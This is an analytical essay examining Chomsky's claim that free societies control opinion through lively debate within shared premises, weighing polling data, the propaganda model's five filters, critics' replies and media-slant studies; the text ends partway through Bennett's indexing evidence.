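# Framing and agenda control: how debate within accepted premises limits what public discussion can reach

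## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Framing and agenda control are ways of steering a public discussion without silencing anyone in it. Whoever picks the issues, the options or the wording can influence where the discussion ends up. Noam Chomsky, the American linguist and critic of US foreign policy, drew on these ideas to argue that free, democratic societies keep opinion in line by encouraging lively, open public debate in which all the prominent sides share unstated premises that none of them disputes. This can be called bounded debate.

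Chomsky's standard example is the Vietnam War, in which American troops fought for the government of South Vietnam from 1965 to 1973. In an October 1986 interview with the broadcaster David Barsamian, published as *Propaganda in the US vs in the USSR* (1992), he said that the major newspapers and networks carried a lively argument between "hawks" and "doves". Hawks held that the United States could win if it kept fighting. Doves answered that it probably could not, that the cost was too high, and that perhaps it was killing too many people. According to Chomsky, both camps accepted that the United States had a right to wage the war, which they called the "defense" of South Vietnam. He saw it as an attack on South Vietnam by the United States, which had first installed the government that invited it in. He said the discussion excluded people who thought the war was wrong because aggression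 is wrong.

Chomsky classes the doves' complaint that "we are killing too many people" as tactical because it doesn't question the right to fight, but it is a moral objection. How narrow the debate looks therefore depends on which premise the critic focuses on.

Chomsky uses Anthony Lewis, a *New York Times* columnist, as an example of the most dovish position in mainstream debate about the Vietnam War. In *The Common Good* (1998), a book of interviews, Chomsky quotes Lewis's judgement that the war began with "blundering efforts to do good" and had become "a disastrous mistake" by 1969. He then imagines *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, writing the same about Afghanistan in 1980. American readers would have seen at once that such a column ignored whether the Soviet Union had any right to invade.

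The sentence people usually quote is on page 43 of the same book. Chomsky says there that the smart way to keep a population docile is to "limit the spectrum of acceptable opinion, but allow very lively debate within that spectrum". He argues that the debate gives people a sense that free thinking is going on, while the limits reinforce what everyone has assumed.

Answering Barsamian, Chomsky explains why a free country would limit debate this way by comparing it with the Soviet Union. A state that rules by force can announce its doctrine openly. Everybody recognises it as the official line, and the authorities care little what people privately think as long as they obey. A government that cannot easily use force against its citizens has to worry about their thoughts, because people who can organise and publish may act on them. An openly stated doctrine invites disagreement, so the doctrine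 is assumed rather than stated. C. P. Otero, who edited a collection of Chomsky's essays, wrote that democratic systems leave their basic assumptions "presupposed but not asserted", and Chomsky endorsed the phrase. *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), by Chomsky and the economist Edward Herman, makes the related point that propaganda is harder to see where the media are private and no official censor exists. Its "propaganda model" explains the limits on debate by the way ownership, advertising and sourcing filter the news.

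The idea that rulers depend on opinion is much older. Chomsky, in *Force and Opinion*, takes it from David Hume, who was struck by how easily the few govern the many and concluded that governors "have nothing to support them but opinion". Hume applied this to the most despotic governments as well as the freest, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Soviet rulers hardly minded what their subjects thought.

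A closer precursor is Walter Lippmann, an American journalist who worked on propaganda during the First World War and wrote of "the manufacture of consent" in *Public Opinion* (1922). Lippmann thought that the common interests of a large society mostly escape the public, and that a specialised class has to manage them. Chomsky reads this as a recommendation that the specialised class use propaganda to produce the public's agreement. Lippmann's chapter is more ambivalent. He describes persuasion as a new and regular instrument of popular government, and says that nobody yet understands the consequences.

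Lippmann supplies the aim but not the method. Excerpts from Chomsky's *Media Control* on chomsky.info say wartime propaganda succeeded because the educated classes supported it and nobody could deviate from it. That is nearly the opposite of allowing debate within accepted premises. The idea that vigorous argument could serve the same aim came later.

Writers on the left and the right both use the quotation from *The Common Good*. On the left it usually accompanies an attack on corporate media like the one in *Noam Chomsky on Media, Politics, Action* (Stark, 1998). That profile, written for a radical student paper, calls the effective range of mainstream debate as narrow as in any totalitarian system. On the American right, libertarians with little sympathy for the rest of Chomsky's politics quote the sentence to complain that "extremist" means someone who disagrees with both Hillary Clinton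 and Mitt Romney. Anyone whose views get little airtime can use the quotation, which is a good reason to pin down what it asserts. But as *Knowledge, morality and hope* (Cohen and Rogers, 2006) points out, Chomsky presents his social ideas sketchily and often only when an interviewer prompts him, so any precise version of the claim is a reconstruction.

### Agenda, frame and presupposition

An *agenda* is the set of issues, or of options on one issue, that is under discussion or up for decision. Parents who ask a child whether to have a bath before or after dinner have left "no bath" off the agenda. In *The Common Good*, Chomsky gives the US Telecommunications Act of 1996 as a political example. He says public discussion dealt with how to hand public airwaves to private companies and never with whether to do so.

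A *frame* is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations prominent and leaves others out. A butcher can truthfully label the same mince "80 percent lean" or "20 percent fat". "Defense of South Vietnam" and "attack on South Vietnam" work in a similar way, but they also contradict each other on the facts, and Chomsky thinks only the second is true.

A *presupposition* is an assumption that a sentence relies on but does not assert. Whether you answer yes or no to "Have you stopped snoring?", you concede that you used to snore, and you can avoid conceding it only by objecting to the question. In a talk on chomsky.info (2008), Chomsky applies this to the American argument over Iranian "interference" in Iraq. Commentators could say that Iran was interfering or that it was not, but either way they took it for granted that the United States, which had invaded and occupied Iraq, was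 not itself the outsider.

Chomsky's thesis is mainly about presuppositions. A missing agenda item is fairly easy to notice once somebody mentions it, and a rival politician can attack a frame by offering another. A premise that both sides need to have their argument is harder to challenge, because neither side gains by raising it. So evidence that agendas or frames influence people gives the thesis some support, but it does not establish that shared premises influence them too.

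### Four claims in one

The thesis bundles together four claims, and a reader could accept the first while rejecting the rest:

1. Public debate stays within limits.
2. The limits serve powerful interests.
3. The limits shape what people think.
4. This controls opinion better than open suppression does.

Researchers can check for limits on debate by naming a premise, such as that the United States had a right to fight in Vietnam, and counting how often major outlets carried anyone who denied it, much as Daniel Hallin coded television coverage of the war. Rare or marginal denials would support the claim, and regular, respectful coverage of them would count against it. Researchers have to name the premise beforehand, because every argument rests on some common ground and a critic who looks afterwards will always find a shared assumption. Chomsky's remark that a smart system encourages dissident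 views makes the claim harder to test, since it allows a defender to count visible dissent as confirmation. The missing view must also have been seriously held at the time, because the absence of a fringe view, such as that the earth is flat, shows little. In the Vietnam case it was seriously held, since the antiwar movement was divided over whether the war was a terrible mistake or a product of imperialism, according to *The Antiwar Movement in the United States*.

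The claim that the limits on debate serve the powerful would be better supported if those limits shifted when elite interests shifted. It is not enough that powerful people like the result. Chomsky says that after the communist Tet offensive of early 1968, corporate America decided that the Vietnam War cost too much, and about a year and a half later newspapers began, timidly, to criticise it. This order of events fits the claim, but it would also fit a press that was reacting slowly to the same bad news from the battlefield. Limits that hurt the powerful, or that followed the tastes of readers or the habits of reporters, would be evidence against the claim.

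To find out whether the limits on debate shape what people think, researchers need experiments in which people see different versions of a debate, or surveys that follow the same people over time. Counting newspaper articles cannot settle the question, since readers may not believe what they read. If many people held a view that the debate left out, that would be evidence against such an effect.

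The comparison with open suppression is the hardest to test. Testing it requires measuring belief under both systems, and people in a censored country may not tell a pollster the truth. Chomsky is right if citizens of censored countries privately doubt the official doctrine more than citizens of free countries doubt the shared premises of their press, and probably wrong if censorship often produces sincere belief. His own evidence about the Soviet Union is thin. In a passage from *The Chomsky Reader* on chomsky.info, he says "I don't know much about Russian public opinion" and then imagines how a man on a Russian street would react.

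### The 1982 poll

Chomsky himself cited evidence that seems to count against the idea that limiting debate controls what people think. Shortly after telling Barsamian that opponents of aggression had no place in the discussion, he mentioned a 1982 poll in which over 70 percent of Americans called the war "fundamentally wrong and immoral". If limiting debate controlled opinion, a view excluded from the debate ought to be rare, but a large majority held this one.

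The figure is genuine. It comes from the *1982 Chicago Council Survey*, sponsored by the Chicago Council on Foreign Relations, a private body now called the Chicago Council on Global Affairs. Gallup interviewed 1,547 adults in person in late October and November 1982, and almost three-quarters of them felt that the war "was more than a mistake; it was fundamentally wrong and immoral". The share had not moved since the *1978 Chicago Council Survey*, when 72 percent agreed with the same statement.

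Chomsky's paraphrase is slightly off, in a way that matters. He told Barsamian that people chose "wrong and immoral" and not "a mistake", and he repeated the point years later in an online reply to a reader, *Polls, Free Markets and Vietnam*. But the statement said *more than* a mistake, and people agreed or disagreed with it as it stood. Nobody offered them "mistake" as a rival answer. (The later reply also dates the first such result to 1969. The Council ran its first survey in 1974.)

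People tend to agree with statements that an interviewer reads out, and a question that offers two sides gets different answers. In April 2000 CBS News and the *New York Times* asked whether the American role in Vietnam was "a noble cause" or "wrong and immoral". According to PollingReport, 37 percent chose noble cause and 35 percent wrong and immoral, while 8 percent volunteered that it was wrong but not immoral. CBS News' *Poll* reported a split of 33 to 40 in 1995. Fading memories may explain some of the drop from the Council's numbers, but by Chomsky's account the Council's figure stayed about the same for decades, which suggests that the wording is the reason.

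The same CBS series suggests that the wording affected the answers. In 1983, 77 percent said the country should have stayed out of Vietnam, only slightly above the Council's figure from a few months earlier. It seems that nearly everyone who regretted the war, for whatever reason, would call it immoral once the interviewer supplied the word. In 2000, 60 percent said the country should have stayed out, but little more than half that number picked "immoral" when they had an alternative. Regret was again more common than moral condemnation in 2025. Axios' *Poll* (2025) reported that, in a poll for the fiftieth anniversary of the fall of Saigon, 62 percent said the United States should have stayed out and 44 percent said the war was not justified.

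Chomsky says that the director of the study took the 1982 respondents to mean that too many Americans were being killed. He prefers to take them at their word, and fairly complains that in all those years no one asked a follow-up question. The sociologist Howard Schuman had asked something close to it in 1971. *Two Sources of Antiwar Sentiment in America* sorts the reasons that Detroit residents gave, in their own words, for opposing the war. Campus protest rested on moral objections, but the wider public seemed disenchanted largely because the war was not producing a victory. Schuman granted that this distinction was oversimplified, and answers from one city in 1971 can't establish what the whole country thought in 1982. Still, if he was right, most of the war's opponents were closer to Chomsky's doves than to people who reject aggression on principle.

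In the 1978 survey, 66 percent of the public said that the United States had been a force for good in the world since the Second World War. With 72 percent calling the Vietnam War immoral, at least 38 percent must have said both (72 + 66 − 100). These people had given up the premise about Vietnam but kept the larger one about their country, which gives Chomsky's thesis some support.

It does not fully resolve the problem, because even 35 percent, the low figure from 2000, is a lot of people to hold a position that Chomsky describes as "virtually inexpressible in the mainstream".

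Chomsky replies that the method works best on the educated. He says it worked with "virtually 100 percent effectiveness" on people with more schooling, but only partly on the general population, where years of dissent and organising weakened its effect. Educated people read more, so they take in more of the propaganda. Part of their work as teachers, journalists and officials is to pass it on, and people find it hard to keep saying what they do not believe. They also belong to the privileged group whose outlook the propaganda expresses.

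The direction of this claim is about right for the 1960s. *Who Protests War* (2013), a post on the blog of the Society for US Intellectual History, summarises a 1979 study of Vietnam War polls by William Lunch and Peter Sperlich. From the beginning of the war, people on lower incomes favoured withdrawal more often than people on higher incomes. Between 1966 and 1969, young, white, middle-class, college-educated men overwhelmingly supported the war. In a 1964 survey, 53 percent of college graduates wanted to send more soldiers, according to *Dove Sentiments Among Blue-Collar Workers*, a comment in the magazine *Dissent*.

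The evidence does not support "virtually 100 percent." Lunch and Sperlich also found that working-class Americans were in considerable agreement about the war with people who had postgraduate schooling, who by Chomsky's account should have been the most thoroughly indoctrinated. The people Schuman identified as moral critics of the war were on university campuses. In the 1982 survey that Chomsky cited against the educated, the Council also questioned 341 leaders from government, business, universities, the press and elsewhere, who were about as close to Chomsky's propagandists as a pollster could get. They were less ready than the public to condemn the war, as he would predict, but the Council reported them divided on whether it was immoral.

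A first test of the reply would take little work. An archive at the University of Michigan holds the Council's data as *American Public Opinion and U.S. Foreign Policy, 1982* (1984), and a researcher could break down the answers by education. If Chomsky is right, agreement that the war was immoral should fall as education rises, and keep falling beyond a first degree. Even that pattern would be ambiguous, because education is correlated with income, age and party.

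Chomsky's reasons can be tested against each other because they lead to different predictions. If exposure to propaganda is the cause, heavy newspaper readers should accept the shared premise more than light readers with the same schooling and income. If the cause is the job, journalists and officials should differ from equally educated dentists. If the cause is privilege, acceptance should vary with income but not with reading. Surveys that had followed the same people through the war would be better still, since they could show whether the belief came before or after the reading.

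Passing those tests would support the thesis but also narrow it, because a method that fails with most of the public controls only the opinions of a minority. Chomsky can accept this limit, because he thinks the general population barely takes part in political decisions. But the claim is then about who decides policy, and the evidence for it would have to come from policy decisions more than from opinion polls.

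## Why would a free press keep debate within limits?

No American official tells newspapers which premises to leave alone, so if debate does stay within limits, something else must keep it there. Chomsky attributes the limits to the five news filters of the propaganda model. The model is largely the work of his co-author Herman, who recalled in *The Propaganda Model* (2000) that he was mainly responsible for the chapter that introduced it.

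### The five filters

Ownership narrows the news because a large news organisation costs so much to start. In Britain in 1837, a national weekly cost less than £1,000 to launch and broke even at 6,200 copies, according to figures Herman and Chomsky take from historians James Curran and Jean Seaton. The *Sunday Express*, launched in 1918, spent over £2 million before it broke even. Only rich people and companies could pay that much, and by the 1980s the owners of American television networks included General Electric, which had large interests in weapons and nuclear power. Such owners can influence the news without telling reporters what to write, because they set the company's general aims and choose its top managers, who can hire people who fit in.

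Advertisers favour papers whose readers have money. A paper with plenty of advertising can sell for less than it costs to produce, while a paper without it has to charge more or spend less. The *Daily Herald*, a British daily, had 4.7 million mostly working-class readers in its last year, almost double the combined readership of *The Times*, the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian*. It had 8.1 percent of national daily circulation but only 3.5 percent of the advertising revenue, and it did not survive the 1960s. Advertisers could deprive it of revenue without objecting to any of its articles, but sometimes they do object to content. In 1985 the conglomerate Gulf + Western stopped funding WNET, a public television station, after it showed a documentary critical of multinational companies in the Third World.

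Sourcing matters because reporters need a dependable supply of news every day. Their employers therefore station them at places like the White House, the Pentagon and police headquarters. Official statements are also cheap to use. A reporter can quote them without much checking, but an accusation against officials takes expensive research and may bring a libel suit. Official bodies also turn out far more material than their critics can. In one year the US Air Force issued 45,000 news releases, besides 615,000 for servicemen's home-town papers. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker peace organisation, managed about 200 a year. (A narrower account of this filter, indexing, says only that the range of reported views follows the range among influential officials.)

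"Flak" is Herman and Chomsky's word for complaints, lawsuits, boycotts and threats against the media. Anyone can write an angry letter, but it takes money or power to make a complaint expensive for a news organisation. General William Westmoreland, who had commanded US forces in Vietnam, sued the broadcaster CBS for $120 million with the backing of a conservative legal foundation. The income of Accuracy in Media, a group that attacks news organisations from the right, rose from $5,000 in 1971 to $1.5 million in the early 1980s, and at least eight oil companies contributed. After such a fight, an editor may drop similar stories before anyone complains.

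The remaining filter is ideology, which in 1988 meant anticommunism. Journalists who share an ideology may not notice that it is a premise, and those who reject it risk being labelled communist sympathisers. This filter comes closest to bounded debate because it could explain why opposing sides argue from the same assumption, while the others mostly explain why a story or a speaker is missing. *Consent as a Commodity*, Dolan's (1988) review of the book, quotes Herman and Chomsky as writing that people absorb such assumptions "largely without awareness".

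Some of these filters also operate where the press is not free. In *The Propaganda Model after 20 Years*, Herman and Chomsky told Mullen (2009) that any media serving an elite will adapt to sourcing and flak, including the media under Stalin and Hitler. Much of the explanation for why private, competing companies would keep debate within limits therefore has to come from ownership and advertising.

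### Why its authors deny that it is a conspiracy theory

Herman and Chomsky call the arrangement a "guided market system", in which many people, acting separately and for ordinary reasons, produce similar coverage. They told Mullen that these reasons include common sources, laziness, copying, shared biases and fear of stepping out of line.

One of their examples compares reporting on Turkey and Poland in the early 1980s. Washington supported Turkey's military government, so American officials had little reason to help a reporter who wanted to write in 1981 about torture and the crushing of trade unions there. The reporter would have had to find the victims and check their accounts at the newspaper's expense, and government and business groups would probably have complained about the result. Covering the Polish government's attack on the Solidarity trade union at about the same time was easier,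 because officials in Washington were eager to talk about it. The Polish story could therefore get more space without anyone forbidding the Turkish one.

Herman and Chomsky's denial is fair, though their language has sometimes invited the charge. The communications scholar Robert Entman objected to their remark that coverage of the 1973 Paris agreement on Vietnam was "designed by the loyal media to serve the needs of state power". Herman protested that Entman had added the word "consciously" before "designed". Entman had added it, but "designed" already seems to imply conscious intent. Herman and Chomsky also accept that the media and the government occasionally coordinate, but they regard such cases as exceptions that the model does not need.

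### What the model predicts

Mullen discussed three hypotheses with them:

1. Where the elite agrees, the media serve its interests uncompromisingly.
2. Where companies rather than the state control the mass media, the five filters shape coverage.
3. The model, and research that supports it, will meet with neglect.

When elites disagree, the model allows for more open coverage. Herman expected gun control, school prayer and abortion to get more varied treatment than trade, taxation and economic policy, because elites are divided on the first three or care less about them. He also thought well-organised campaigns could win good coverage, especially in local disputes. But on most questions of war, he and Chomsky expect elite disagreement to produce only the kind of argument that hawks and doves had over Vietnam. The example they gave Mullen was a set of articles in the *New York Times* of 23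 November 2008 advising the incoming president, Barack Obama, on Iraq and Afghanistan. By their account, the contributors disagreed about whether force was useful, but all assumed that the United States had a right to use it.

The propaganda model's prediction that scholars will neglect it is a weak test of the model. Scholars might ignore a model because it threatens them, because its authors come from outside the field, or because they think it is wrong. It is also unclear whether they have ignored this one. Pedro-Carañana, Broudy and Klaehn (2018) write in the introduction to *The Propaganda Model Today*, a collection by supporters, that the model has attracted "significant scholarly attention from around the world" but has also suffered marginalisation.

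### Worthy and unworthy victims

Herman and Chomsky test the model mostly with paired examples. They compare coverage of two similar events, one that embarrasses an enemy of the United States and one that embarrasses an ally. They ironically call the victims whose suffering gets attention "worthy" and the others "unworthy".

The best-known pair concerns murdered clergy. In October 1984 Polish secret policemen killed Jerzy Popieluszko, a priest who supported Solidarity. In *Manufacturing Consent*, Herman and Chomsky compared the coverage of his death with that of 100 religious victims in Latin American countries that the United States supported. The hundred included Óscar Romero, the archbishop of San Salvador, whom an assassin shot in March 1980, and four American churchwomen whom Salvadoran national guardsmen raped and murdered that December. They report that the *New York Times* gave Popieluszko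 78 articles, 1,183 column inches and three editorials, and gave the hundred others combined 57 articles, 604.5 column inches and no editorials.

Per victim, Popieluszko got about 137 times as many articles (78 against 0.57). That ratio exaggerates the gap, because no newspaper gives every death in a long series its own run of stories. Romero is a better comparison, since he was a more senior churchman than Popieluszko and got 16 articles, about a fifth as many. The four American women got 26 between them, leaving 15 for the other 95 people.

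The journalist Nicholas Lemann offered a simpler explanation in the *New Republic*. He argued that the press concentrates on a few subjects at a time, and that Popieluszko was murdered when it was concentrating on Poland, while Romero was murdered before it had really turned to El Salvador. Chomsky (1989), in *Necessary Illusions*, checked this by comparing the *New York Times* index entries for El Salvador in 1980 with those for Poland from August 1984 to July 1985. Excluding entries about the murders, he found slightly more for El Salvador.

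This check is useful, but it does not fully answer Lemann's point, because most of each twelve-month period falls after the killing. If the press started paying attention to El Salvador in the spring or summer of 1980, the total for the year would be high even though few reporters were following the country in March. A count of the three months before each murder would have been a better test. There was also more to report in Poland, because the authorities there put Popieluszko's killers on trial within months and no such trial followed Romero's death.

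Herman and Chomsky's comparison of elections comes closer to measuring the limits of debate, because it looks at which questions reporters raised. They coded articles about elections in El Salvador, whose government the United States supported, and in Nicaragua, whose Sandinista government it was trying to overthrow. *Further Reply to the Langs* (Herman and Chomsky, 2004) highlights the sharpest contrasts. Freedom of the press came up in 28.6 percent of the articles about Nicaragua and in none of those about El Salvador. Disruption by rebels came up in 53 percent of the articles about El Salvador and in none of those about Nicaragua. The rebel figures could partly reflect what the rebels did in each country, but the press-freedom figures are harder to explain away, because a reporter can ask about press freedom at any election.

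Comparing two well-matched cases can rule out the idea that coverage depends only on the scale of the harm, but it cannot show which filter was responsible, or whether any of them was. In the Popieluszko case, ownership, advertising, sourcing, flak and ideology all favoured the Polish story, and so did the patriotism of American readers. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to compare news organisations that differ in one of them.

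### The critics and the replies

The sociologists Kurt Lang and Gladys Engel Lang accept that the filters exist and that government and business have a large advantage in making news, but they dispute the evidence that propaganda is the media's main function. Lang and Lang (2004) argue in *Noam Chomsky and the Manufacture of Consent for American Foreign Policy* that Chomsky picked his cases to make a political point and never arranged them into a critical test. Most of the cases are about foreign news, where the model should fit unusually well. Few newspapers keep staff in distant countries, so reporters there depend on embassies and on experts with government connections.

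Herman and Chomsky (2004), in *Reply to Kurt and Gladys Engel Lang*, answered that their tables were not anecdotes. They had compared coverage of 31 topics in the Central American elections alone and had applied the model to subjects as different as terrorism, the wars in Indochina and the 1981 attempt to kill the Pope. If the method works in these cases, they wrote, "it has proved its value, whatever our process of selection".

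That last step does not follow. Careful coding can establish bias in the cases studied, some of which were among the most important stories of the period, but a claim about the media in general depends heavily on how the cases were chosen. A stronger test would list every large massacre or disputed election over, say, twenty years and sort them by whether the government responsible was a friend or an enemy of the United States before counting the coverage.

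Herman and Chomsky do better with a specific comparison, between coverage of the mass killings in Cambodia under the communist Khmer Rouge and in East Timor under Indonesian occupation in the late 1970s. *New York Times* coverage of East Timor fell to zero in 1977 and 1978, when by their account the killing was at its worst. The Langs pointed out that Indonesia had barred reporters from the territory. Herman and Chomsky gave a strong reply on access, that thousands of Timorese refugees in Lisbon and Australia were as easy to reach as the Cambodian refugees on the Thai border whom reporters did interview. They are less convincing on the scale of the two events. They dismissed the Langs' figure of two million Cambodian dead as originating in a fabrication and relied instead on American officials' estimates from the 1970s, but most later estimates run from about 1.5 to 2 million.

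As for the complaint about foreign news, Herman also applied the model to domestic issues, including labour disputes, chemical safety, health insurance and the North American Free Trade Agreement, though mostly without counts like those for Popieluszko. Corner (2003), in *The model in question*, also values the studies of how American media report US foreign policy, but sees very little new theory in the model for European researchers.

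Another objection is that no press coverage could refute the model, since a defender can always attribute visible dissent to a divided elite or call it merely tactical. *Manufacturing Consent* even lists a study that contradicts the model as an example of flak, one of the model's filters. The study, a book by Peter Braestrup, argued that the press had been too gloomy about the Vietnam War after the Tet offensive.

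Herman replied that every model is deterministic to some degree, and that critics should identify wrong predictions or offer a better model. He and Chomsky also denied that strong public opposition to US policy in Central America refuted the model. Chomsky argued that the existence of Soviet dissidents does not disprove that *Pravda* served the state. The model describes what the media produce, which may include propaganda that fails to persuade the public.

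The *Pravda* argument is sound, but the model still doesn't address whether the limits on debate change anyone's mind. Herman and Chomsky told Mullen that the effectiveness of propaganda is "variable and uncertain" and that they do not try to measure it.

The model can be tested. Sustained attacks in the major media on an aim the elite shares would count against it, provided that researchers measured elite agreement independently of the coverage, for example from votes in Congress or the statements of business associations. Herman's own account contains what looks like a failed prediction. American elites were divided over Central America in the 1980s and much of the public was hostile to government policy, so the model should have led him to expect fairly open coverage. He instead found a subservience that "arguably exceeded" what the model might have anticipated, and he treated this as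 further support for the model rather than as an error in its prediction.

Daniel Hallin, among others, objected that the model leaves out journalists' independence. He argued that professional standards are central to how the media work. The Langs add that reporters and officials cooperate only while they need each other. Reporters with enough prestige can force a subject on politicians who would rather avoid it. Herman answered that newspaper owners encouraged professionalism to gain legitimacy, and that reporters who follow its rules learn to trust official sources. About 700 journalists, many of them sceptical, attended the Salvadoran election of 1982, and the US government still got the publicity it wanted. Elsewhere, Herman and Chomsky accept that journalists have "some limited autonomy".

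Herman has the stronger case in this exchange, partly because Hallin concedes so much. Hallin wrote that policy and elite debate in Washington could account "almost entirely" for the broad patterns in how television framed Central America. But this concession mainly supports the sourcing filter. It gives no reason to think the press would have behaved differently with other owners or without advertising.

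### Owners, advertisers and readers

The economists Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) tested the commercial filters more directly in *What Drives Media Slant?*, which examined whether a newspaper's political slant follows its readers or its owner. They picked out 1,000 phrases that one party used much more than the other in congressional speeches in 2005. Republicans, for instance, said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. They then measured how closely the language in the news pages of 433 daily papers resembled each party's speech.

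Newspapers' slant followed the politics of the local population, which explained about 22 percent of the differences in slant between papers in the same state. The owner's identity explained about 4 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Since a newspaper might also shape its readers' politics, the researchers repeated the analysis using local church attendance, which predicts how people vote but which a newspaper is unlikely to change, and the relationship held. They also estimated, imprecisely, that a typical paper would lose about 18 percent of its variable profit by moving one standard deviation away from its most profitable slant.

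This is good evidence against the view that press barons each impose their own party's line. It is much weaker evidence against the propaganda model, because the index only places a paper somewhere between the two parties in Congress. It cannot detect premises that both parties share, which are the subject of Chomsky's thesis. Similarly, comparing owners cannot measure the effect of what they have in common, and Herman and Chomsky's point is that the owners are alike in being rich and tied to other large businesses.

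Gentzkow and Shapiro acknowledge that owners may still influence coverage of subjects in which they have a special stake. They cite work by Martin Gilens and Craig Hertzman on the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which Chomsky uses as an example of a debate with a missing option. Newspapers whose parent companies stood to gain from the act covered it more favourably.

Television provides a clearer case of an owner changing the news. *Local News and National Politics* (2019), by Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain, followed local stations that the conservative broadcaster Sinclair bought in 2017. Compared with other stations in the same markets, these stations shifted time from local to national politics, and their coverage moved to the right. They also lost a few viewers, which suggests that Sinclair was not only giving its audience what it wanted.

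There is similar evidence on advertising. Drivers want to know about car safety recalls, but manufacturers would prefer that they didn't. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (2021), by Graham Beattie, Ruben Durante, Brian Knight and colleagues, found that American newspapers ran less about recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years.

These studies make it likely that owners and advertisers can influence coverage when their own money or politics is at stake. But findings about coverage of car recalls may not apply to debate about the right to wage war, and none of the studies measures whether commercial pressure keeps a shared premise from being debated.

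### Journalists' politics and readers' tastes

Gentzkow and Shapiro found little sign that journalists slant the news by putting their own liberal views into it, as many American conservatives believe. Staff in newspapers' Washington bureaus mostly live and work in the capital, far from the paper's readers, yet the slant of their stories followed those readers' politics about as closely as the rest of the paper did. This test is not powerful, because many papers have no such bureau. Liberal sympathies would also be a strange reason to give more space to the victims of communist Poland than to those of right-wing governments in Latin America. Journalists could still share a broader belief that their country means well, but that belief would be part of the ideology filter rather than a competing explanation.

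Audience tastes are a more serious rival explanation. They explain partisan slant better than ownership does, and they might also explain the difference in coverage between worthy and unworthy victims, if Americans prefer to read about their enemies' crimes. Readers' interest in people like themselves does not explain that difference, because the *New York Times* gave four murdered American women a third as many articles as one Polish priest.

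The two explanations should predict different coverage where the public disagrees with the elite. Herman offers NAFTA as an example. He says that polls consistently found substantial majorities against the agreement while news coverage and opinion columns favoured it, and that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* harshly criticised the unions' lobbying but not that of business. This may not count against the idea that papers print what their readers want, because people who buy those two papers are richer and better educated than the average American and may well have liked the agreement more. Herman and Chomsky would answer that papers seek out such readers because advertisers pay to reach them, which makes the readers' taste part of the advertising filter. To test the two explanations against each other, researchers would have to compare papers whose readers are equally well off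 but which depend on advertising to different degrees.

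## Does news coverage follow the range of debate among officials?

The propaganda model explains why a free press might keep debate within limits, but it offers no simple way to find those limits. Several researchers have suggested that they match the range of opinion among officials. If they are right, newspapers will criticize a policy while prominent politicians attack it, and criticize it much less once those politicians stop, whatever the public thinks.

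### Hallin's three spheres

Hallin (1986), in *The "Uncensored War"*, sorted political subjects into three spheres by how journalists treat them. The *sphere of consensus* contains the things everyone supposedly agrees on. Rosen (2009), a press critic who popularised the scheme, quotes Hallin's remark that journalists here feel no need "to present opposing views or to remain disinterested observers". In the *sphere of legitimate controversy*, journalists report both sides and keep their own opinions out of it. The *sphere of deviance* contains views that journalists ignore, ridicule or expose as a threat.

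An American election involves all three. Delli Carpini (1990), in *Vietnam and the Press*, notes that the press never debates whether to hold elections, reports on both the Republican and Democratic nominees, and seldom covers fascists or communists. The US broadcasting regulator once put this outer boundary in writing. Its Fairness Doctrine required stations to air opposing views on public issues, but the agency wrote in its guidelines that it did not intend "to make time available to Communists".

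Debate within accepted premises takes place in the sphere of legitimate controversy, while the premises themselves belong to the sphere of consensus. In 1961 the *New York Times* described an American general as assessing "how Washington can best stop the Red advance" in Vietnam. Readers could disagree about the best method, but the wording presupposed that Washington should stop the advance. When the Republican National Committee challenged President Kennedy over Vietnam early in his term, it asked only for a full report on what he was doing there and promised to back "any policy which will block the Communist conquest" of the region. The *Times* objected even to this, warning in an editorial that undue publicity could harm the effort.

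Hallin read all of the paper's Vietnam coverage from 1961 to 1965 and a sample of network evening news from August 1965 to the ceasefire of January 1973. In a 2018 interview, the Oxford Research Group's *The Media and War*, he said he had found that the media were "more followers than leaders" in the change of opinion. Many American conservatives, by contrast, believed that hostile reporting, above all on television, had lost the war. Early television coverage was mostly positive and showed little of the horror. It became more critical as policy-makers decided that the war was unwinnable, and as the public and the troops turned against it. The Los Angeles Times' review of *The Uncensored War* said Hallin showed that the American media never questioned the country's objectives. Chomsky makes a similar claim about the same war.

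In Hallin's account, the media followed the public and the soldiers as well as officials. His spheres are also hard to use as a test. If researchers classify views as deviant because journalists ridicule them, the finding that journalists ridicule deviant views is circular. Researchers need to locate the boundaries between spheres without relying on news coverage.

### The indexing hypothesis

Bennett (1990) proposed the indexing hypothesis in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States*. According to this hypothesis, journalists at leading news organisations match the range of views in their news and editorials to the range that officials express in mainstream government debate. Only officials with enough power to affect the outcome count, so a single senator with unusual views does not widen the range. Outsiders get into the news when they agree with one of these officials.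 Otherwise they tend to appear in a bad light, as protesters or lawbreakers.

Indexing can happen even when journalists don't like the government. Bennett suggests that liberal reporters air liberal criticism whenever someone in power is making it and stop when that person stops. He thinks this is why the supposedly liberal press attacked President Nixon over Watergate but was milder about the Reagan White House's covert activities, which Democrats in Congress had chosen not to pursue as hard.

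Journalists can defend following official debate as responsible. Unlike politicians, reporters aren't elected, so a reporter who seeks out opposition that no politician will voice may seem to be pushing a private agenda. Bennett once asked Tom Brokaw, who presented NBC's evening news, why the network had virtually dropped El Salvador after 1984, when Congress stopped fighting the administration about it. Brokaw replied that Bennett was faulting the news for not serving Bennett's politics, and asked what the media were supposed to do once Congress had fallen silent. An ABC report showed a map on which Cuba turned red and sent a red arrow to Nicaragua, which then infected El Salvador. An ABC executive defended the report by arguing that the map accurately described the government's analysis.

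Bennett tested the hypothesis on the *New York Times*'s coverage of Nicaragua, where the Reagan administration wanted Congress to fund the contras, rebels fighting the Sandinista government. Two coders used the newspaper's published index to record who had expressed an opinion about the policy, and on which side, in 2,148 news stories and opinion pieces from January 1983 to mid-October 1986. US government officials and institutions supplied 604 of the 889 opinions in news stories. Americans outside government supplied 139, and many of those were presidential candidates.

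Bennett then divided the coverage into 17 periods and compared opposition in Congress with opposition on the editorial and opinion pages. The two rose and fell together. The correlation (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one) was 0.63 when he subtracted supportive opinion pieces from hostile ones, and 0.76 when he counted hostile pieces as a share of all the opinions in the paper.

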